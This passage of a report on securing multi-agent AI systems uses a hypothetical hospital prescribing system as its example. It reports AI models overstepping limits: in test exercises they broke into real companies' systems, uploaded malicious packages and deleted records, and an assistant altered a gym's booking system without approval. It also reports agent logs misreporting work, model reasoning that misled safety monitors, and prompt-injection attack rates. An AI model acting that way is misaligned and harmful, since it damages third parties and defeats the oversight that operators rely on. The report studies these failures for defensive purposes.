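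The other tests targeted individual agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts. *LivePI* (2026) compared several places where hostile text can appear, such as emails and local documents. One part of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) covers legal work. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four production agent frameworks, including Codex and Claude Code.

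| Source | System attacked | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Teams with no added defence | 0.0% (GPT-5.5), 1.5% (Claude Fable 5), 24.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 36.1% (GPT-4.1) |
| *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* | Pipelines of agents | 61–72% |
| Paul and Nandy | Six agents on 2024 models | 43% through tool results, 31% between agents |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Single agents on 13 models | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
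| *LivePI* | Agents on five models | 10.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 29.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | Agents doing legal work | 9.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 66.2% (GPT-5.2) |
| Feng and colleagues | Agents whose attacker controls both the user's messages and the tool results | Up to 93.9% on average |

The 93.9% figure is a poor guide to the danger from a letter, because an attacker who also controls what the user types is more like a malicious member of staff. The competition's low rates also need careful interpretation. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates are also lower because an attack in most scenarios had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, and because the denominator includes every exploratory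 attempt.

An attacker can usually try more than once. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. If the attempts without safeguards were independent, about 25 would have made success nearly certain, so some cases evidently resist repeated attempts. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. If an attacker placed hostile text in a hospital's shared memory, they would get another attempt each time an agent read it, without doing anything more.

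Later agents in a pipeline seldom repair the damage from a prompt injection. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* found that the system recovered from fewer than 10% of injections with every model tested. Subtle attacks also tend to succeed more often than blatant ones. In the legal tasks, switching the recipient of an email succeeded up to 88.2% of the time with GPT-5.2, while eliciting discriminatory profiling succeeded less often. An attack that changed a medication dose would be more like switching the recipient than eliciting profiling.

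Newer models resist hostile instructions better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, achieved the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. But a low attack success rate can also reflect weakness, as with one open model in the legal tests that followed fewer hostile instructions partly because its limited context made it miss them. GPT-5.5's score of zero comes from a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking it as immunity to attackers who adapt. The hospital should also test its own type of input. In *LivePI*, attacks placed in local documents, the closest match to a scanned letter, had success rates from 0.0% against Claude Opus 4.6 to 50.0% against GLM-5.

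### What defences achieve and what they cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap in CaMeL by giving agents two channels. One carries the orchestrator's instructions to a worker, which the harness prevents from depending on any tool result. The other carries anything learned from a tool, in sealed variables that the worker's planning model can't read. With this version, called multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded against any of the five models. With 949 attacks per model, the true success rate for each could still be as high as 0.4%.

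Giving each agent ordinary CaMeL had already cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, or about nine successes in 4,745 attacks, all of them boundary laundering. The measured benefit of the second channel is therefore small, and the case for it depends more on the proof and on the likelihood that real attackers would target the handoffs.

The loss of usefulness is larger. On 112 simulated industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for those two. Most of the loss occurs because the planning model must write the whole program before seeing any results. If a result shows that another step is needed, the agent can't add it.

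The medicines system might lose less, since its steps always run in the same order. Any loss would affect unusual patients, for example when a letter refers to a second letter that the program has no step to fetch. CaMeL also protects the sequence of actions more than the truth of the data. Untrusted text can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs, and a false dose can still pass through the sealed channel. CaMeL has optional rules about which data may go where, but Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without them.

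Paul and Nandy combined four other defences: signed messages, filters at every agent boundary, restricted tools, and monitoring for unusual traffic between agents. They report that the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, but their figures for the four categories of attack average 3.2%, so the exact result is uncertain. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow, which hardly matters for a drug order.

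False alarms would matter more. The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate content. If that rate applied independently to each of the medicines system's six internal messages, about 13% of harmless orders would trigger an alarm, or about 260 of the 2,000 orders a day. Paul and Nandy also credit signatures with cutting attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. That seems optimistic as a general estimate, because a signature proves only who sent a message, and a deceived agent can validly sign hostile text.

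In tests, restricting tools stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role and added no delay. Attacks between agents still succeeded 31% of the time, since permissions limit what a deceived agent can do but don't make it harder to deceive. Restricting tools still looks like the best first safeguard for a hospital to add, because the restriction holds even when the model fails, whereas a filter has to recognise each new attack.

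### The six-agency guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the fullest official statement so far on securing agents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories, which the NSA (2026) also summarises. The examples in the middle column come from the guidance, and those in the right column apply the categories to the invented hospital.

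| Risk category | An example from the guidance | In the medicines system |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, so an attacker who compromises one minor tool can approve payments | The record agent can also send orders |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up, and poor separation lets an attacker reach the billing agents | A test version keeps its access to live records |
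| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts | An agent that should clear a backlog leaves out slow checks |
| Structural | Agents accept one another's invented outputs, then select a malicious tool | One misread letter shapes every later step |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide the cause | Nobody can tell which agent left out the warfarin |

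A real failure will often belong to several of these categories. For example, prompt injection appears under behaviour, but its consequences depend on privilege.

The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This means returning a system to a known good state, separating agents so that a compromise of one doesn't spread, and having an agent stop and call a person when it is uncertain. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or eliminating the task may carry less risk.

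The guidance probably means that an organisation should start with safer work, such as booking a hospital's meeting rooms, and be able to justify each extension. Taken literally, its advice to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" would rule out the medicines system, because that system uses patients' records. But the guidance also describes agents already at work in critical infrastructure and defence, and sets out controls for high-stakes actions.

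The agencies propose that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, with human approval added when the stakes are high. Relying on several agents looks weak given the evidence on shared blind spots, because copies of one model that read the same hostile letter may all be deceived.

The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) that the guidance has no legal force, though it may influence regulators. It contains more than 100 recommendations, so an organisation with a limited budget has to choose among them. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed that people should be able to review agents' actions and reverse them where necessary.

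AI agents can take actions that they cannot undo. In a small case in August, a customer's AI assistant changed an Australian gym's live booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It also removed another customer, who had not chosen to use an agent, from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The reports describe one assistant, and no attacker was involved.

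### When the test environment is open to the outside

The most serious boundary failures disclosed in 2026 were four incidents, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise required the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Every run involved a single Claude instance, so the incidents are evidence about individual agents rather than teams.

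Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter others at the company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued. In a fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

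In the remaining incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it. It obtained passwords and other credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted production records. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise. In later reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope would therefore have helped, but much less than closing the network connection.

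In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. The later account is better supported because it draws on experiments that changed the evidence the model saw. Mythos 5 carried on even when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything and further safeguards are active.

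The incidents also show that a model's reasoning can mislead monitors that read it. Anthropic found that one new set of these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably in tests. A hospital's checker could fail in the same way if it read the drafting agent's explanation before examining the order.

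Other developers have had similar failures. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another test, by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions.

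Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) covers one Meta model, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) covers Gemini. Neither case is good evidence about teams of agents, because several agents can run on one model and we can't tell how many were involved from the model's name.

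Newer models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

For the medicines system, the practical danger is that agents could affect patient care during a silent trial, which is meant to leave care unchanged. Telling an agent in its prompt not to write to patient records won't stop it if its credentials allow writing. Before the trial, an engineer should use each agent's credentials to try every forbidden action, including changing a dummy patient's record, sending an order for that patient and reaching the internet, and confirm that the hospital's systems refuse. The engineer should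 repeat the test after every change to the network or the harness. Someone should also watch the traffic during the trial, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

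## Deciding where people must review and approve

Even if the hospital's systems block every forbidden action, the medicines system can still hurt someone with a permitted one, such as an order for the wrong drug. The order program therefore has an approval point, a step at which it stops until a person accepts or rejects the next action. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues, how much an agent may do between approval points is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is.

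### Four ways to supervise agents

| Form of oversight | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Errors visible in a single request, before they take effect | Harm from a combination of actions, and errors that a tired reviewer no longer notices |
| Approve only consequential actions | The same errors, but only in the listed actions | Mistakes in earlier steps that looked harmless, such as an incomplete list of medicines |
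| Review a sample afterwards | Faults that recur | Most one-off errors, and it comes too late to prevent the ones it finds |
| Watch and interrupt | An agent drifting off course over many steps | Fast actions, and omissions that leave nothing to see |

People who approve every action one at a time can still miss a harmful sequence of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. A pharmacist could make the same kind of mistake by approving an order to stop a stomach-protecting drug and, twenty minutes later,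 approving a painkiller that makes that drug necessary.

Sampling finds errors only after cases are finished. Suppose pharmacists check 50 cases a day, and 1% of all cases contain an error they would recognise. They have about a 40% chance of finding at least one error on a given day and a 97% chance over seven days. That is good enough to discover that letters from one clinic never open properly, but the patients will already have taken the drugs.

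Live supervision suits a single conversation, such as those physicians oversaw in a study of AMIE, Google's diagnostic system. It is less suitable for the medicines system, because an order can go out while the supervisor is looking at another patient.

People can also oversee agents before they start work. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits in advance and work out a plan with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing the result. Plans seem to get more attention than single requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans are partly a matter of taste, though, so a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous.

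An approval point can also let the reviewer edit an action, not just approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product that can hand an action back to a person, who changes its details before it runs. With a similar feature, a pharmacist who spots a wrong dose could correct it immediately.

### How many reviewers the medicines system needs

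Suppose the medicines system takes on 40 cases an hour, about half of the hospital's 2,000 orders a day. Suppose also that the hospital has expanded its job, so that each case now ends in six consequential actions, such as ordering an antibiotic, changing the dose of a current medicine and writing to the patient's own doctor. A person must approve each one, and each approval takes 30 seconds. The number of reviewers needed is

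$$\frac{40 \times 6 \times 30\ \text{seconds}}{3600\ \text{seconds}} = 2$$

Handling 240 approvals an hour takes two people working full time. This assumes that they take no breaks, never telephone a ward, and receive requests at an even rate, which they won't. If reviewers can realistically spend 80% of each hour on approvals, the hospital needs 2.5 reviewers.

If the hospital then extends the system to all its patients without hiring more reviewers, 480 requests will arrive each hour, and two reviewers working at the old pace will clear 240. The backlog will grow by 240 an hour, so after an eight-hour shift 1,920 requests will be waiting and a new one will take eight hours to reach a reviewer. Some infections need treatment sooner than that. The reviewers can only keep up by spending 15 seconds on each request, and they will probably drift towards that pace without anyone deciding to lower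 the standard.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some idea of what reviewers can do in that time. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from a simulated office agent, half of which would have broken the user's stated rules. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
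|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's rules and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The researchers varied the information, not the time, so this doesn't prove that hurrying causes mistakes. But a reviewer with 15 seconds can't read evidence that took the volunteers more than 30. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Pharmacists would presumably do better than volunteers recruited through social media, but half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe. A pharmacist might go a whole day without seeing an unsafe one, which makes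 it harder to stay alert. Thirty seconds is probably too little time to review a drug order.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

The hospital can reduce the load by asking how bad the worst likely result of each action is, and whether staff can undo the action before it does harm.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Worst likely result | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the antibiotic | Until a nurse gives it | Severe | Approve first |
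| Change the dose of a current medicine | Until the next dose | Severe | Approve first |
| Write to the patient's own doctor | No | A privacy breach, or wrong advice that another doctor follows | Approve first |
| Request a routine blood test | Until someone takes the blood | Minor | Sample |
| Set a reminder for the ward pharmacist | Yes | Minor | Sample |
| Add a labelled note to the record | Yes, if the old version remains | Moderate if others rely on it | Sample, more often |

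That leaves 120 approvals an hour, so the two reviewers can spend a minute on each. It would be better for the system to present the three actions for one patient together. The reviewers would then have 40 decisions an hour, with three minutes for each, and could see how the actions fit together. Reviewers can still miss unsafe requests when actions are grouped. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both the full log and the combined view.

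The table needs regular review because whether an action can be undone depends on who acts next. A note in a patient's record is easy to undo until another agent uses it to choose a drug. Some decisions may also need a person regardless of the calculation. The usual example is the use of force in war.

Figures from other fields can understate the human review load. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a model classified only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents as irreversible. Almost half of all the calls were for software engineering, where developers can restore an earlier version of a file. The model also had no information about what happened after each call.

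Whoever fills in the table has to settle as many decisions as possible in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreaching actions. Those who saw only the requests a model passed on to them blocked 54%. A third group wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action and blocked only 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they received. Yan recruited part of this group afterwards without random assignment, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. All three groups reported feeling in control, which suggests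 that a hospital shouldn't judge the process by its reviewers' impressions.

### What people do when they supervise agents

Nearly all the usage data comes from programming, where the same person often gives the task and approves the actions. In the data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer ones. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it stops.)

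Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting are mostly routine. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users steer more, but the figures don't establish whether they would stop a dangerous action in time. Most of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed need a user within ten steps, so this question comes up quickly in most products.

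By the summer, the approval rate in Claude Code was 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 48% believed they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. Most (77%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported, so people probably review requests less carefully than the figures suggest.

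*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not have judged it.

### What reviewers miss

In the largest experiment on this kind of review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The 13.6% figure shouldn't be applied to pharmacists, because the testers were working in a mock environment where mistakes had no consequences for them,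 and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval in its own product. The decline within a session is more worrying, because at 120 requests an hour each of the hospital's reviewers would pass 50 in 25 minutes.

More time per decision doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced an error the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed one. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that the hospital should choose reviewers who know medicines well over those who know the software well.

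People were more careful after a visible failure, but apparently not for long. When a hidden error came straight after a task with an obvious one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The groups were small and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Over months, the bigger danger may be that reviewers lose the skill they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because someone who only approves finished work gets less practice at doing it. This position paper draws on research about automation in general, so it is better evidence for how reviewers lose skill than for how quickly. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and having them keep practising the underlying work.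 A pharmacist might spend half of each week prescribing and checking without the system.

The hospital should test its reviewers as well as its agents, because a high approval rate could mean either that careful reviewers are finding few errors or that they approve everything without checking. It could plant orders it knows are bad in the approval queue and count how many the reviewers stop at different times of day. The order program would be set to discard any planted order that a reviewer approved.

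### Why several agents are harder to review

Agents that work in parallel produce requests in parallel, so a reviewer may have to switch between questions about one patient's kidneys and another's allergies. Each request also has a longer history behind it. The original medicines system generates six internal messages per order, which at 40 cases an hour makes 240 messages, not counting searches and database results. One of the main concerns Reid and colleagues list about multi-agent systems is oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

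Much of the work is also hidden from reviewers. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that it was impossible to see what the sub-agents were doing or which instructions they were following. Delegation can make an unauthorised task look authorised, because someone who reviews only the worker agent sees it doing what the orchestrator told it to do.

A summary could make review easier, but an agent usually writes it and can get it wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of a system that operates a web browser. In one session the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the log. In another task the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six participants affected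 noticed. Participants often accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the two designs were tested on different tasks.

The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. A neat summary of the antibiotic order could have the same effect on a pharmacist. For the patient on warfarin, it would show a short list of medicines with no conflicts, because the record agent never opened the scanned letter. The screen should therefore include facts that the harness records independently, especially which documents no agent has opened.

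Attackers may also target reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to produce harmless-looking summaries that they will trust.

### Automated monitors

An automated monitor checks each action before it runs and blocks it, allows it or passes it to a person. The best-documented example is the auto mode that Claude Code now uses by default on most plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it allows actions that can't change anything and edits inside the project folder, which version control can undo. A model judges all other actions in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking, and the second reconsiders whatever the first flagged. When several agents work together, the monitor checks each assignment before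 a worker agent receives it and the worker's whole history when it finishes. The system stops and calls a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

The argument for monitors is that fatigue doesn't affect them. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands when given the same ones as the 1,053 testers, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't asked for. That comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

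Monitors could also make human review more useful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited and compares two hypothetical guards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends 500. The second nominally provides more oversight, but its reviewer may be approving actions out of habit by the time a dangerous one arrives.

In an earlier test, auto mode's monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. If those rates held for the medicines system, and one in 1,000 of its 5,760 consequential actions a day were harmful, the monitor would flag about 28 actions a day, five of them harmful. A pharmacist could spend ten minutes on each flagged action and finish in under five hours, whereas approving all 5,760 at 30 seconds each would take 48 hours. But about one harmful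 action a day would go through unreviewed. Because the test included only 52 actions of this kind, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

How much review a system needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. The second system was probably better at flagging its own doubtful cases, and a hospital can test a system for this before buying it.

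The main objection is that a monitor built on the same model as the agents may share their errors, as copies of one model do when they vote. Anthropic reduces one form of this risk by hiding the agent's explanations and tool results from the monitor, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The agent's explanations therefore can't mislead the monitor, which did worse in tests when it had access to the hidden material. But hiding this material doesn't remove blind spots that both models acquired in training, and it creates a new one, because a monitor without access to the letters can't detect that warfarin is missing.

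People can also miss the same dangers as a monitor. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all 1,053. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Careful experts might raise it much further, and Anthropic warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A pharmacist who can phone the doctor is well placed to catch that mistake.

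Another answer to the objection is to use an ordinary program as the monitor instead of a language model. Hossain and colleagues built one that records where every file came from and compares each action with the user's rules. It detected 107 of 120 violations. When it could block actions, successful attacks against one agent fell from 52 in 120 to 6, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. But it depends on complete records. When some were missing and the program blocked anything it could not verify, only 77% of harmless tasks finished. The hospital could apply the same idea to the warfarin case with a single rule that stops the order program from sending an order while the patient's record contains a document that neither an agent nor a person has read.

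## Testing in medicine, from simulated patients to the clinic

A rule that stops an order while a document is unread would make the medicines system safer, but the hospital would still need evidence that patients do better with the system than without it. Medical researchers usually gather this evidence in stages. A system first answers fixed cases, then talks to simulated patients, then works through past records. Next it runs on live cases, silently at first and later under supervision, and a randomised trial compares care with and without it. The system makes some decisions alone only after these stages. Developers often skip or combine stages.

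| Stage | Real system | Is it multi-agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cases | MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic panel | Borderline, since one model plays five doctors |
| Simulated patients | AMIE for disease management, from Google | Yes, with two agents |
| Past records | A stroke system from Shanghai | In name, but it is closer to a workflow |
| Past records | A cognitive-screening system from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group | Yes, while its agents tune the prompt |
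| Silent trial | Treatment plans that AMIE wrote at a Boston clinic and nobody there saw | No |
| Supervised use | AMIE's conversations at the same clinic | No |
| Randomised trial | AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes in Kenya | No |
| Limited autonomy | A prescribing pilot in Utah | Unclear |

The systems with results from live care have the fewest agents, so nearly all the evidence on medical multi-agent systems comes from the early stages of testing. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents published up to July 2026 and found that benchmarks, simulations, past records and small expert reviews still dominate. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) cites another review of more than 500 medical AI studies, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and 5% used real patient data.

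### Fixed cases: Microsoft's diagnostic panel

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive benchmark. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. A separate model has the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. Another model grades the diagnosis, and the researchers add up what the tests would have cost.

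In MAI-DxO, one model plays five doctors. They rank the likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch costs and check for consistency. It isn't clear whether each role has its own context, which it would need to count as a separate agent.

The most accurate version, running on OpenAI's o3, diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly, while 21 practising physicians averaged 19.9%. This comparison favours the system because the physicians were all generalists, they could not use search engines or other outside help, and the journal picks cases because they are hard. A more useful comparison is with o3 alone, which got 78.6% right and ordered tests worth $7,850 per case. The standard panel got 81.9% right for $4,735, and a version with a budget got 79.9% right for about $2,400. The standard panel's gain in accuracy over o3 was not statistically significant, so the main benefit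 of the panel structure was lower spending on tests.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, then confirmed the answer with a targeted test, for a total of $795.

Fixed cases are good for this kind of comparison because every system faces the same patients, but they reveal little about ordinary practice. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the panel would diagnose a disease in someone who didn't have one. When a system ordered a test that the published case never mentioned, the model with the case file made up a plausible result. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and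 Nori (2025) call MAI-DxO a research demonstration and say it is not approved for clinical use.

Scores on fixed questions can also be fragile. In one experiment that Handler describes, researchers changed multiple-choice questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". The questions still required the same medical reasoning, but some models lost more than a third of their accuracy.

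### Simulated patients: AMIE and the actors

Actors playing patients can give vague answers, express worry and come back for a second visit. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios that each ran over several visits. Specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning non-inferior, meaning no worse than the physicians' by more than a set margin, and rated its plans more precise. This version is a multi-agent system. Google says one agent talks to the patient while another works out the treatment plan from hundreds of pages of clinical guidance. A newer version that handles video calls also has several agents, and Google has tested it only with actors.

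An actor's illness comes from a script, so researchers know the right answer and can safely include emergencies, but the script also limits what can go wrong. A simpler version of AMIE has since talked to real patients, which gives some idea of how well results with actors carry over. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), real patients tended to rate AMIE lower than actors had, especially on trust. Fewer than half thought it seemed honest or would keep their information confidential. AMIE's advantage over physicians in earlier simulations, where the physicians had to use text chat, disappeared when physicians could see patients normally.

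### Past records and new stroke cases

Researchers can also use past records to test systems on real patients instead of scripted patients. Because the outcomes are already known, they can check predictions made years ahead without waiting. *CARE-AD*, a multi-agent system, looked for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in old clinical notes and reached an accuracy of 0.53 ten years before diagnosis. If half the patients in such a test later developed the disease, that would be barely better than chance.

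The Shanghai system recommends emergency treatment for stroke, where doctors must decide quickly whether to dissolve a clot with a drug, remove it with a catheter, or give standard medicines. Yan, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, tested it on 1,776 past cases from two hospitals and 144 published case reports. One component summarises the case, the next takes the model through four diagnostic steps, and the last limits the answer to four options. Yan and colleagues call these components agents, but the components run in a fixed order and don't appear to call any tools.

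With the framework, the accuracy of the best model, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 68.5% to 83.0%. Yan and colleagues removed or swapped components to see which helped. On average, the short diagnostic steps added 6.3 percentage points over a direct question, the fixed options added 3.8 and the summary added 0.6. Most of the gain could therefore come from a better prompt for a single agent. Part of it may also come from easier marking, because the models without the framework answered in free text, which an automated grader had to interpret.

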